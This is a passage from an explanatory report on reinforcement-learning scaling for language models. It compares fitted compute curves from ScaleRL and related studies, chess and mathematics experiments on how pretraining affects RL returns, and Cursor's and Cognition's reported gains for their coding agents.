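Two changes to the recipe had large effects on the estimated ceiling in the early tests, and both concern the calculation that corrects for staleness. A token's probability may have changed by the time the training software uses the token, so the software multiplies the token's contribution by the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

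The team first changed the loss, the formula that turns scores into weight updates. With the loss from the DAPO recipe, a token stops contributing once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. CISPO caps the ratio but lets every token keep contributing, and GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer. Both alternatives reached substantially higher ceilings than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling also depended on the exact limit set on the ratio, whereas CISPO gave much the same result across the limits they tried.

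The other change was to use 32-bit precision in the model's last layer. The program that generates answers and the program that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio. The higher precision reduces this mismatch, and it raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Most other choices mainly affected efficiency, meaning how soon a run approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues include in this group how the loss averages over tokens and answers, how advantages are scaled, and penalties for long answers. The largest gain in efficiency came from PipelineRL, which reduces idle time by sending new weights to the generating processors as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an answer. Because the study measures compute in GPU-hours, which include idle time, better engineering shows up as more efficient learning.

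The distinction between choices that move the ceiling and choices that affect efficiency is not entirely firm. When the team removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, every version reached a ceiling within 0.02 of the others. Going back to the DAPO loss mainly made learning less efficient, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. Going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it hurt Scout. The components' effects probably overlap, so each one matters much less in a good recipe than in a poor one. The paper is also inconsistent about methods like PipelineRL, which the abstract lists among the choices that affect efficiency but an appendix counts among the few that move the ceiling.

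The early ceilings are also less certain than the later ones. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 hours. The fit leaves out the first 1,500 hours, and evaluations were roughly 150 hours apart, so the ceiling is estimated from around 13 points, compared with about 75 for the longest run. The improvement from 0.52 to 0.61 is too large to dismiss as noise, but 0.52 is an estimate of where the unstable run would have ended up if it had stayed stable.

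### Batch size, answer length and model size

The larger runs used the ScaleRL recipe but varied the amount or kind of training. The first row of the table shows the standard run.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | Midpoint (C_mid, GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, 768 rollouts per step | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 8B model, 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| 8B model, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
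| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| 8B model, mathematics and code: mathematics | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| 8B model, mathematics and code: code | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |

Larger batches and longer answers each raised the performance ceiling by about 3.5 points, but the model approached it more slowly. At 4,000 GPU-hours, according to the fitted values, the standard run had made 70% of its eventual gain and the large-batch run only 15%. A comparison at that point would have favored the smaller batch, which ends up lower. Developers who test recipes in short runs before committing to a long one could therefore choose the worse recipe. Fitting curves helps only if the short runs last long enough to show where each curve is heading.

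A larger batch also helped performance on outside benchmarks, a benefit that the validation score did not show. In the small-batch runs, benchmark scores stopped improving while the score on held-out problems from the training set was still rising. A fit to held-out problems can therefore miss a plateau in the performance that users care about. For the settings in the table, Khatri and colleagues found that higher validation scores generally went with higher benchmark scores.

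Model size had the largest effect. Scout's ceiling was ten points higher than that of the standard 8B run, and Scout passed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Scout also cost more to pretrain, so the comparison doesn't show that using a larger model is cheaper overall. But it does show that one model's ceiling isn't a limit on RL in general. A developer whose 8B run had stopped improving at 0.60 could still have reached a higher score by applying RL to a larger model.

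### Mathematics and code in one run

ScaleRL's closest experiment to software work is a run on a mixture of mathematics and coding problems. For the coding problems, the model had to write programs that passed a set of tests. It wrote each answer in one go, with no codebase to explore and no chance to run its code and try again.

Both scores followed the S-shaped curve and continued roughly as the early fits predicted, but the mathematics curve was steeper. Mathematics (B = 2.05) made most of its gain within a ninefold increase in compute, while code (B = 1.09) took about a 68-fold increase to make the same share of its gain. If that difference is real, code scores keep improving over a larger increase in compute, with smaller gains per tenfold increase. The comparison comes from a single run with one mixture of problems, and Khatri and colleagues describe their results on mixed training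 as preliminary.

### Sixty-three runs with no ceiling below 100%

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model much more widely. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. Instead of the pass rate they fitted the failure rate, L, with a power law:

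log L = −k × log C + E

E sets the starting level and k sets the rate of improvement. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−k). With an illustrative k of 0.1, a model that fails on 50% of problems would fail on 39.7% after ten times the compute and on 31.5% after a hundred times. The pass rate would rise by 10.3 points and then by 8.2, although each tenfold increase would remove the same proportion of the remaining failures. The formula puts no ceiling on the pass rate below 100%.

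This appears to contradict ScaleRL, where a power law gave the wrong answer. The difference probably comes from how far each team trained. Tan and colleagues plot results for up to about 50,000 problems, or roughly one pass through the training set. Khatri and colleagues leave the first pass out of their fits because the score rises so steadily there. A power law can fit that early period well and still fail later.

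The study is more informative about model size. Larger models improved faster for the same compute, but the advantage shrank as models grew. The rate of improvement followed k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N), where N is the number of parameters, K_max is the rate's upper limit and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half that limit. A fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's rate. At low budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the larger one because each step used less compute, so it could take more steps. Four Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, followed the same formula at lower scores, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to Qwen.

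Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating problems during training. They kept total training fixed and gave a 7-billion-parameter model fewer problems, more often. Performance didn't drop noticeably with up to 25 repetitions, but the model overfitted at 100. If this also held for coding agents, developers could reuse environments, which are expensive to build, instead of building as many. But these runs lasted only about 100 steps, and a model that had longer to master each problem would gain less from seeing it again.

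In an earlier version of their study, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training on mathematics brought only marginal gains on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and that larger models became worse at logic puzzles. So even a reliable curve for mathematics wouldn't show how the same model's programming performance changes with RL compute.

### Why a good fit settles so little

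In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a second run added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the S-shaped curve both fitted almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), and were often nearly indistinguishable. They separated only after that. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added coding problems began to level off on several benchmarks and on average, as the S-shaped curve had predicted. The straight line increasingly overestimated the second run's scores. The team ran each mixture only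 once, so it's hard to say whether the coding problems caused the difference.

Their test was harder than the one in ScaleRL because it used outside benchmarks as well as problems like those in training. Predictions were reliable on mathematics benchmarks but less so on coding and planning, where scores varied more. Averages over many benchmarks varied less than scores on any single one, which is a reason to distrust a trend line fitted to one coding benchmark.

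The team also explains mathematically why both curves fit. In their simplified model, RL shifts probability from strategies that don't work to strategies that do. Neither formula matches the resulting score exactly, but both approximate it over a short range, with an error that shrinks roughly as the square of the range's length. Either curve should therefore have a high R² over a short range, whether or not a ceiling is near.

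*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits straight lines to most of its runs instead of estimating a performance ceiling, arguing that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably unless a run is long enough to reach it. The paper compares the slopes of these lines and finds that they depend on how much pretraining the model has had.

Checking whether a fit is stable is a limited test of whether it will hold at much larger scales. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a study of models that generate their own training problems, fits the ScaleRL curve to a long run and reports that leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. On a logarithmic axis, however, the last 30% of a run covers only about a sixth of the distance of a tenfold increase. The predictions described above also cover a short range. The 100,000-hour run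 doubled the compute used for fitting, the Scout run reached 2.8 times, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues stopped just short of double. None comes close to a tenfold increase, the scale on which developers have been expanding RL.

### How to divide a fixed budget

A curve for one recipe also doesn't show whether allocating the same compute differently would have improved performance more. Cheng, Xie and colleagues, in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this for rollouts only. They measured compute as the number of problems per step, times the rollouts per problem, times the number of steps, and varied all three while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They used an easy set of problems, which the model solved 30% to 60% of the time before training, and a hard set, which it solved at most about 6% of the time.

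The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget. Runs with few rollouts improved quickly and then flattened, while runs with many started slowly and kept improving for longer. On the easy set, the best number stopped rising at 512, and going as high as 2,048 added nothing even at the largest budgets. The limit was lower on the hard set, where runs with many rollouts per problem used much of their compute on problems the model never solved. The number of problems per step mattered far less. On the easy set, varying it changed the validation score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for rollouts per problem.

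Cheng, Xie and colleagues think interference, in which learning one problem damages performance on another, explains why their result differs from simple theory. That theory would favour more steps over more rollouts, because extra rollouts only make each update less noisy. Some problems that the model could solve about half the time at the start had no successes by the end of training. For equal compute, 128 rollouts per problem in a single pass spread the improvement more evenly than 8 rollouts in each of 16 passes.

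ScaleRL seems to conflict with this, since varying the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 made almost no difference. But that is only the bottom of the range tested in *IsoCompute Playbook*, and ScaleRL held the total batch fixed. Both results could hold if only large changes in group size make a difference. This matters for coding agents because Golubev and colleagues used ten rollouts per task, and hundreds would take far more compute. The trend in *IsoCompute Playbook* also held for two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, but every experiment used single-turn answers.

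Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided the RL compute budget among three types of work: generating rollouts, updating the weights, and scoring the answers. They kept total compute roughly fixed for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When a simple rule scored the answers, the best runs of the 3-billion-parameter model spent about 72% of the budget on updates. When a second model also scored the reasoning, the best share fell to about 44%. The share fell because the scoring model used part of the budget, and the paper notes that the drop doesn't mean the model needed less learning.

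The exact percentages probably have little use beyond this setting. Each problem had only two rollouts, so with pass-or-fail scoring the model learned from a problem only when exactly one succeeded. The training also used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights. The best runs under the five scoring methods got between 69.8% and 71.4% right on a 500-question test, where the sampling error is about two points. Wilhelm and Kao don't claim that any one split is best in general.

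Their accounting is still useful for coding agents, which can use up a compute budget in more ways. Running a test suite takes processor time, and using another model to judge code quality takes GPU time. While an agent waits for a program to compile, its GPUs may sit idle. Plotting performance against GPU-hours would count that idle time, unlike plotting it against arithmetic operations. Two companies could therefore train equally good agents in the same number of steps and report very different returns on compute.

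### The missing fit for coding agents

Nobody appears to have published a comparable curve for RL on multi-turn software tasks. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn RL to future work. Existing fits for software agents measure something else, usually supervised fine-tuning.

*SWE-Master* (2026) trained an agent on up to 60,000 recorded attempts at software tasks, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. The rise was roughly logarithmic until about 48,000 examples, after which more examples helped less. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose log-linearly with training steps for models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters in two harnesses, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.97. However, a comparison table in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists the 32-billion-parameter model as trained by supervised fine-tuning alone. Gains from imitating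 recorded attempts can level off for reasons specific to that method, such as the quality of the attempts, so neither curve predicts how performance would change with more RL.

*EdgeBench* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to agents' performance across 134 real-world tasks and five models, and the fit is very good. However, it plots performance against the time an agent spends interacting with its environment after deployment, not RL training compute. Progress on any single task was irregular, and the smooth curve emerged only as the researchers averaged over more tasks. The same may be true for RL compute, in which case a coding benchmark with a hundred tasks may be too small to show the shape of a curve even if there is one.

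For RL on coding agents, there are training curves but no fits of performance against compute. Together AI reports that its 2025 model DeepSWE went from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified in 200 steps of multi-turn RL. That is a large gain, but 200 steps are too few to show whether an agent would approach a ceiling in the same way as the model in the ScaleRL run, which lasted 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours.

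The amount of computing needed for evaluation is a likely reason for the gap. If a run of that length were evaluated as in ScaleRL, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems every 100 steps, evaluation alone would require nearly 1.2 million rollouts. Graviet and colleagues recorded 23.4 seconds for a scripted sequence of 150 actions on their fastest infrastructure. If each rollout took that long, evaluation would take about 7,700 worker-hours, not counting the model's own computation. A company could evaluate less often or on fewer tasks, but the curve would be noisier.

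Even a curve that fits well might not apply to the way companies train their agents. ScaleRL's ceilings are for training on a fixed set of problems, which a 16,000-hour run goes through about ten times. Cursor never trains on the same task twice, and developers regularly replace the starting model, add environments and revise the recipe. In ScaleRL, changing either the model or the batch size moved the ceiling. When a company changes several of these things at once, its next run follows a different curve, so its results could keep rising from run to run even though each run levels off.

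## Experiments on how pretraining changes the return to RL

When an RL run levels off, the limit could come from RL itself or from the model it started with. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling for Llama 4 Scout than for their 8-billion-parameter model, but the two differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so we can't tell which difference mattered. A cleaner test is to apply the same RL to copies of one model saved at several stages of pretraining. This takes a lot of compute with large models, so most such experiments use small ones, trained on chess or mathematics. Cursor and NVIDIA have tried versions of this test on coding agents.

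### The chess experiment

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* applies the usual sequence of language-model training stages to chess. The team pretrained language models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with reasoning traces, which consist entirely of chess moves and were made by sampling possible continuations from one of the pretrained models. Finally, they trained the models with RL, using GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles with eight attempts at each. Every puzzle has a single correct line of play, and an attempt scored 1 if all of the player's moves were correct and 0 otherwise.

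The team applied RL to models of four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) at different stages of pretraining, for a total of 36 runs of 1,000 to 5,000 steps. To prevent contamination, they removed any pretraining game that contained a position from the puzzles. They tested the models on 1,480 other puzzles in five levels of difficulty, and based their main analysis on the third and fourth levels, where even the best models had room to improve.

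### How pretraining changes the RL curve

The team fitted a straight line to each run's scores:

R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R(C) is pass@1 after an amount of RL compute C.
- C_ref is a fixed reference amount, here 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs).
- R_ref is the fitted score at that amount.
- B is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. (In the ScaleRL formula, B stood for the steepness of the S-shaped curve.)

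With made-up values of 0.30 for R_ref and 0.04 for B, a model would score 26% after 10¹⁹ FLOPs of RL, 30% after 10²⁰ and 34% after 10²¹.

R_ref depended almost entirely on the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicted moves in games it had not trained on. Runs with lower loss almost always had higher R_ref, with a rank correlation of −0.99. According to the fitted formula, reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the score at the reference amount from about 14% to 24%.

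B grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Model size had a smaller effect. When the team refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to B. Longer pretraining therefore raised both the model's score after a given amount of RL and its gain from each further tenfold increase in RL.

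B is harder to interpret than R_ref because the straight line approximates one stretch of an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, the slope at any point is

steepness × ln 10 × (share of the total gain already made) × (gain still to come)

Suppose a run with a steepness of 1 will eventually gain 40 points. Halfway through that gain, its slope is 2.3 × 0.5 × 20, or 23 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 90%, the slope is 2.3 × 0.9 × 4, or about 8 points. Two runs with the same ceiling can therefore have very different values of B if researchers measure them at different stages. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models had low slopes because they were already close to their best possible scores. The link between B and pretraining tokens is good evidence that better-pretrained models improved faster over the range of compute tested, but weaker evidence about the scores they would eventually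 reach.

### Whether RL inherits its ceiling

Most of the chess runs ended long before they levelled off, so the team could not estimate their ceilings. The straight line doesn't require a ceiling estimate, but it can't be extended far. In the made-up example above, it predicts a score of 102% after 18 more tenfold increases in compute, and it would become inaccurate well before then.

Only the 20-million-parameter model's ten runs went far enough to start levelling off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. A linear fit on pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation in ceilings. Since these runs shared an architecture, a fine-tuning procedure and an RL recipe, differences in pretraining are the obvious explanation for the nearly fourfold range. This is the most direct evidence that the starting model determines at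 least part of the limit on RL. Confirming it for the larger models would take roughly ten times as much RL compute per run.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its simplified model, the error that remains after unlimited RL is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so quadrupling the data halves the error. However, the model largely assumes this result. It freezes the features learned in pretraining, so RL can never recover information that pretraining missed. Developers such as Cursor instead update all the weights during RL.

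Better pretraining might also make RL faster. In the same model, an attempt earns a reward only if all six of its decisions are correct, so raising the chance of getting each decision right from 50% to 90% raises the share of attempts that earn a reward from 1.6% to 53%. Coding agents also have to get many decisions right on long tasks, although they can often notice and undo a mistake.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

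With a fixed compute budget, each extra pretraining token leaves less compute for RL. The chess team counted about six FLOPs per parameter for each pretraining token and ten for each RL token: two to generate it, two to compare the model with a reference copy, and six to update the weights. For each model size and total budget, they found the split between pretraining and RL that gave the highest pass@1.

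For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the compute budget in the best combination rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, the pretrained model was so weak that extra RL could not make up for stopping pretraining early. At larger budgets, further pretraining reduced the loss less and less, and RL became the better use of additional compute.

Part of this increase probably comes from keeping the model at 20 million parameters, since a model that small soon has little left to learn from more games. When the team also used their fitted law to choose the best model size, RL's share rose only from about 20%, with a 50-million-parameter model, to 28%, with a 680-million-parameter model. The predicted score changed little near the best split, so a developer could get the proportions somewhat wrong without lowering the score much.

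The share need not keep rising. In the mathematical model from Patel and colleagues, it first rose with the total budget and then fell. This appears to be because a longer SFT stage raised the final level that RL reached, which justified spending a larger share of a big budget on SFT. The chess team used the same amount of SFT in every run, so their experiment could not have shown this effect.

Developers can also continue pretraining on material close to the RL tasks, which is often called midtraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested this with a 100-million-parameter model on artificial arithmetic problems. With equal compute, midtraining followed by RL scored 10.8% higher than RL alone on problems much harder than those in pretraining. A developer whose RL gains have slowed may therefore do better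 to return to midtraining than to continue RL.

### What RL changed in the chess models

Pass@1 kept rising with more RL in all four model sizes. Pass@16 rose sharply at first and then more slowly in the smallest model, but stayed nearly flat or even fell slightly in the larger ones. Spending compute on pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same amount on RL. The best split of compute between the two therefore depends on whether users will make one attempt at each task or many.

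A flat pass@16 might suggest that RL only made the models more consistent at puzzles they could already solve. Researchers can check this directly in chess because they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does this for a 50-million-parameter model, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle and tracking the probability of the correct move during RL.

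On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it often took a correct move with a probability below 5% and raised it into the model's top three choices. On one of the hardest, the pretrained model had put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move, and RL made the correct move the model's first choice. But RL also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which makes the correct answer less likely to appear in 16 attempts. Gains on some puzzles and losses on others can leave the average almost unchanged.

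RL also led the models to consider more and better alternative moves, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with long continuations. If coding agents behaved the same way, RL would help them more with choosing the next step than with planning a long task. The chess results are only weak evidence for this, because the fixed format of the fine-tuning traces may have discouraged deep search.

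The fine-tuning may have affected pass@16 too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems. Pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when they applied RL directly to the pretrained model, but pass@32 fell during RL when they fine-tuned the model first. All the chess models were fine-tuned before RL, so their flat pass@16 may not be typical of RL in general.

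### The same pattern in mathematics

The chess team repeated the main experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters, pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 copies of the model at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and ran RL on the same set of about 25,000 problems. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher score at a fixed amount of RL compute, and B again grew nearly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to chess. However, all the copies came from one pretraining run at one model size, so the experiment does not test whether the law holds for larger language models.

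The content of pretraining data can affect the gains from RL more than model size does. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the 50 billion used to train their 1-billion-parameter model, RL produced much larger gains on competition-level problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original 50 billion tokens scored higher both before and after RL but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. These runs continued until scores stopped improving, so they are better evidence about final performance than the short chess runs. The larger model may have been at a disadvantage, though, because it had only 12.5 training tokens per parameter, compared with 50 for the smaller one.

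A small amount of relevant pretraining data can be enough for RL to work. Zhang and colleagues varied how often their pretraining data included simple problems set in an unfamiliar context. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, later RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in that context. At 1%, RL worked even on the hardest problems, which took ten times as many arithmetic steps as the simple ones. By analogy, a coding model whose pretraining data included almost nothing about a programming framework might gain little from RL on tasks that use it, however many attempts it made.

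### Continued pretraining for coding agents

Cursor ran a small coding version of the experiment while developing Composer 2. It started with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model with 30 billion parameters (about 3 billion active per token). It continued the model's pretraining with small, medium and large amounts of compute, then gave each version a short round of SFT and an identical RL run. The versions with lower loss on Cursor's own codebase earned higher RL rewards after the same number of steps.

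Rush announced the results in *A technical report on Composer 2*, writing that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three versions of one model. The experiment also compares the rewards at a single point, not the amount that RL added. If the best version was already ahead when RL began, it could have finished ahead even if all three improved equally. Cursor would need to compare the whole reward curves to find out whether pretraining raises the return to RL, and to train until the curves levelled off to find out whether pretraining raises the ceiling.

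NVIDIA's results give some reason to doubt that loss reliably predicts scores on coding benchmarks. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, gave a 30-billion-parameter model up to 500 billion tokens of midtraining on code changes, whole codebases and recorded agent sessions. After identical SFT, the midtrained model scored 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 60.7% and 55.8% without midtraining. But the team found that loss on code and agent sessions did not track these scores closely enough to guide their choice of recipe. Between 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, the model's loss on code it had not trained on kept falling and its SWE-bench Multilingual score rose by five points, but its SWE-bench Verified score barely changed.

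The choice of training data again made a large difference. Agent sessions were a tenth of the mixture but provided most of the improvement after SFT. Training the model to predict the output of its tools as well as its own actions lowered its SWE-bench Verified score by ten points. Cursor may still be right about its own recipe, because its three versions used the same kind of data in different amounts, and loss is probably a better guide in that case than when choosing between different mixtures. The two companies also measured different outcomes, since Cursor looked at reward after RL and NVIDIA mainly at benchmark scores after SFT.

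Singhal and colleagues ran a brief RL test. The midtrained model began two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and was still ahead after 20 steps, but neither model had improved. They concluded only that the lead survived the start of RL. They also reported that clear gains from RL were hard to get after they had thoroughly fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter model, and that very long SFT can reduce what a model later gains from RL. A higher starting score therefore doesn't always mean a larger gain from RL.

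### From small models to trillion-parameter agents

In chess, mathematics and Cursor's coding experiment, better-pretrained models performed better after the same RL. This probably holds for the largest coding agents too, since there is no obvious reason for it to reverse in larger models. The size of the effect is much less certain. Kimi K2.5, Cursor's starting point for Composer 2, has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest chess model that had RL, or about 47 times as many counting only those active for each token. When the chess team predicted the results of the 680-million-parameter model from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points for the other three sizes. The law was noticeably less accurate just one step above its range, so it is not a sound basis for predictions about models so much larger.

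Chess also leaves out much of what makes RL on software difficult. Its graders make no mistakes, while a software test suite can reject good code or accept bad code. The chess models used a vocabulary of 81 tokens and responses of at most 3,072 tokens, far shorter than a coding agent's history. The chess paper's FLOP counts also omit idle processors and the overhead of running containers.

The best RL shares in the chess study are therefore not targets for a coding company. RL's share of DeepSeek-R1's training was much smaller than the 20% to 28% found in chess, but the graders, costs and models are too different to conclude that DeepSeek spent too little on RL. Cursor faced a different choice. Kimi K2.5 was already available, so Cursor only had to divide its own budget between continued pretraining and RL.

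Better pretraining also raises scores after RL, so a company that gives a new agent both better pretraining and more RL cannot tell from the higher score alone how much of the improvement came from RL.

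## Company reports of RL scale-ups

Cursor and Cognition have each built products by training two coding agents from the same starting model on real software tasks, with much more RL for the later agent. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, argue that major gains in capability are coming from the increase in RL compute, and these pairs are probably the best public test of that view for coding agents. Both companies also improved their data and algorithms between releases, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of RL compute.

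### More RL on the same starting model

Cursor trained Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, with 20 times as much RL. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to RL, Composer 1's RL used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining, slightly more than the 3.75% that Khatri and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-R1.

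Composer 1.5 quickly passed Composer 1 on Cursor's internal benchmark and kept improving, with the largest gains on hard tasks. Cursor concludes that RL for coding brings "predictable intelligence improvements" as it scales, but it didn't publish a forecast from before the run, which it would need to show that the gains were predictable. Besides using more compute, Cursor introduced self-summarisation, which lets the model write a summary when it runs out of context and carry on from there. This may help the model solve more hard tasks even without the extra compute, because it can work for longer.

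Cognition's SWE-1.5 and SWE-1.6 allow a cleaner comparison, because both started from the same pretrained model and Baronio and colleagues tested both in one harness with the same system prompt. They report that available compute increased by two orders of magnitude. SWE-1.5 solved 40.1% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and the preview of SWE-1.6 solved 51.7%, according to the news site Aigazine. Cognition announced this as an 11% gain, which must mean percentage points, because the proportional increase was 29%.

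The preview was a checkpoint from an unfinished run. Cognition trained the released version of SWE-1.6 in a new run. It scored 50.4%, according to *The Dawn of Real-Time Coding Agents* (2026), a case study by Cerebras, the chipmaker that runs the model for Cognition's customers. The two versions scored within 1.3 points of each other and at least ten points above SWE-1.5, so the preview's score is unlikely to have been luck.

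Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are both built on Kimi K2.5. The scores Cursor first announced for them differ by less than two points, but they come from different versions of CursorBench. Cursor's scores for both models on version 3.1 differ by much more.

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 | 9,446 | 30 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 | 14,163 | 40 |
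| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | 15,152 | 37 |

Composer 2.5 gained 11 points while using only 7% more tokens than Composer 2 and slightly fewer steps, so it did not improve simply by working longer on each task. But Cursor changed much besides the amount of RL. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes 25 times as many synthetic tasks and a new way of correcting individual mistakes. If the model calls a nonexistent tool during a rollout with hundreds of tool calls, that error barely affects the final score, so ordinary RL does little to correct it. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trains the model, without the hint, towards those changed probabilities for that turn only.

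Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 may have started RL from different weights. Cursor continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 before RL, and it describes using different optimisers (the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes) for the two models. The 11-point difference therefore reflects the combined effect of all the changes to training, and Cursor has not said how much more RL compute it used.

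### Points per tenfold increase in compute

Only the SWE-1.6 comparison includes both a gain in score and an approximate increase in compute. That increase was about a hundredfold, or two tenfold increases. If the extra compute caused the whole gain, the preview gained 5.8 points per tenfold increase (11.6/2) and the released version gained about 5.2 (10.3/2). At 5.8 points per tenfold increase, one further point takes 10^(1/5.8), or 1.49, times as much compute, and ten further points take about 53 times as much.

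Several things make this estimate rough:

- "Two orders of magnitude" is a round number. If the true increase was 50-fold, the gain was 6.8 points per tenfold, and if it was 200-fold, 5.0.
- Cognition wrote that it had unlocked this much compute, which may describe the capacity it had available and not the amount it used.
- The chips may also have done more work per hour. Baronio and colleagues report that training steps ran six times as fast as three months earlier, after adjusting for batch size. If the hundredfold increase counts chip-hours, and the whole speed-up came on top of it, the model received 600 times as much training. The gain would then be 4.2 points per tenfold.
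- With 731 tasks, chance alone gives the difference between two independent scores a standard error of about 2.6 points. A 95% interval would run from 3.3 to 8.3 points per tenfold, though it should be somewhat narrower because both models attempted the same tasks.

The bigger problem is crediting compute with the whole 11.6-point gain. Cognition also refined its algorithm, added many environments and improved its data, and some of the gain must come from those changes. Even 5.8 isn't a reliable upper limit on compute's contribution, because the effects of compute and the recipe are hard to separate. The older recipe might have become unstable long before using a hundred times the compute, as the first recipe in the ScaleRL study did after 3,500 GPU-hours. In that case, neither the extra compute nor the new recipe would have produced the gain alone.

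Two scores also can't show whether returns are diminishing. The first tenfold increase might have added nine points and the second fewer than three, or both might have added the same amount. Cognition could show which happened by publishing the SWE-bench Pro scores of intermediate checkpoints and the compute used to reach each one.

Cursor did not disclose how much more RL compute it used for Composer 2.5 than for Composer 2, and the gain per tenfold increase depends heavily on that number. If it used three times as much, the 11-point gain works out at 23 points per tenfold increase. If it used a hundred times as much, the gain is 5.5 points per tenfold increase, almost the same as Cognition's. For Composer 1.5, Cursor disclosed a 20-fold increase in RL but described the gain without giving a figure in its text.

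### RL on models that already had a lot of it

Cognition built its next two agents on models that the Chinese company Moonshot had developed and already trained extensively with RL. SWE-1.7 started from Kimi K2.7 Code, and SWE-2 from the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. The scores below come from Pan and colleagues for SWE-1.7 and from Cognition for SWE-2.

| Agent | Benchmark | Starting model | After Cognition's RL | Points gained | Ability gained |
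|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% | 12.2 | 0.53 |
| SWE-1.7 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 8.8 | 0.50 |
| SWE-1.7 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | 4.3 | 0.23 |
| SWE-2 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 | 0.23 |
| SWE-2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 0.54 |
| SWE-2 | DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
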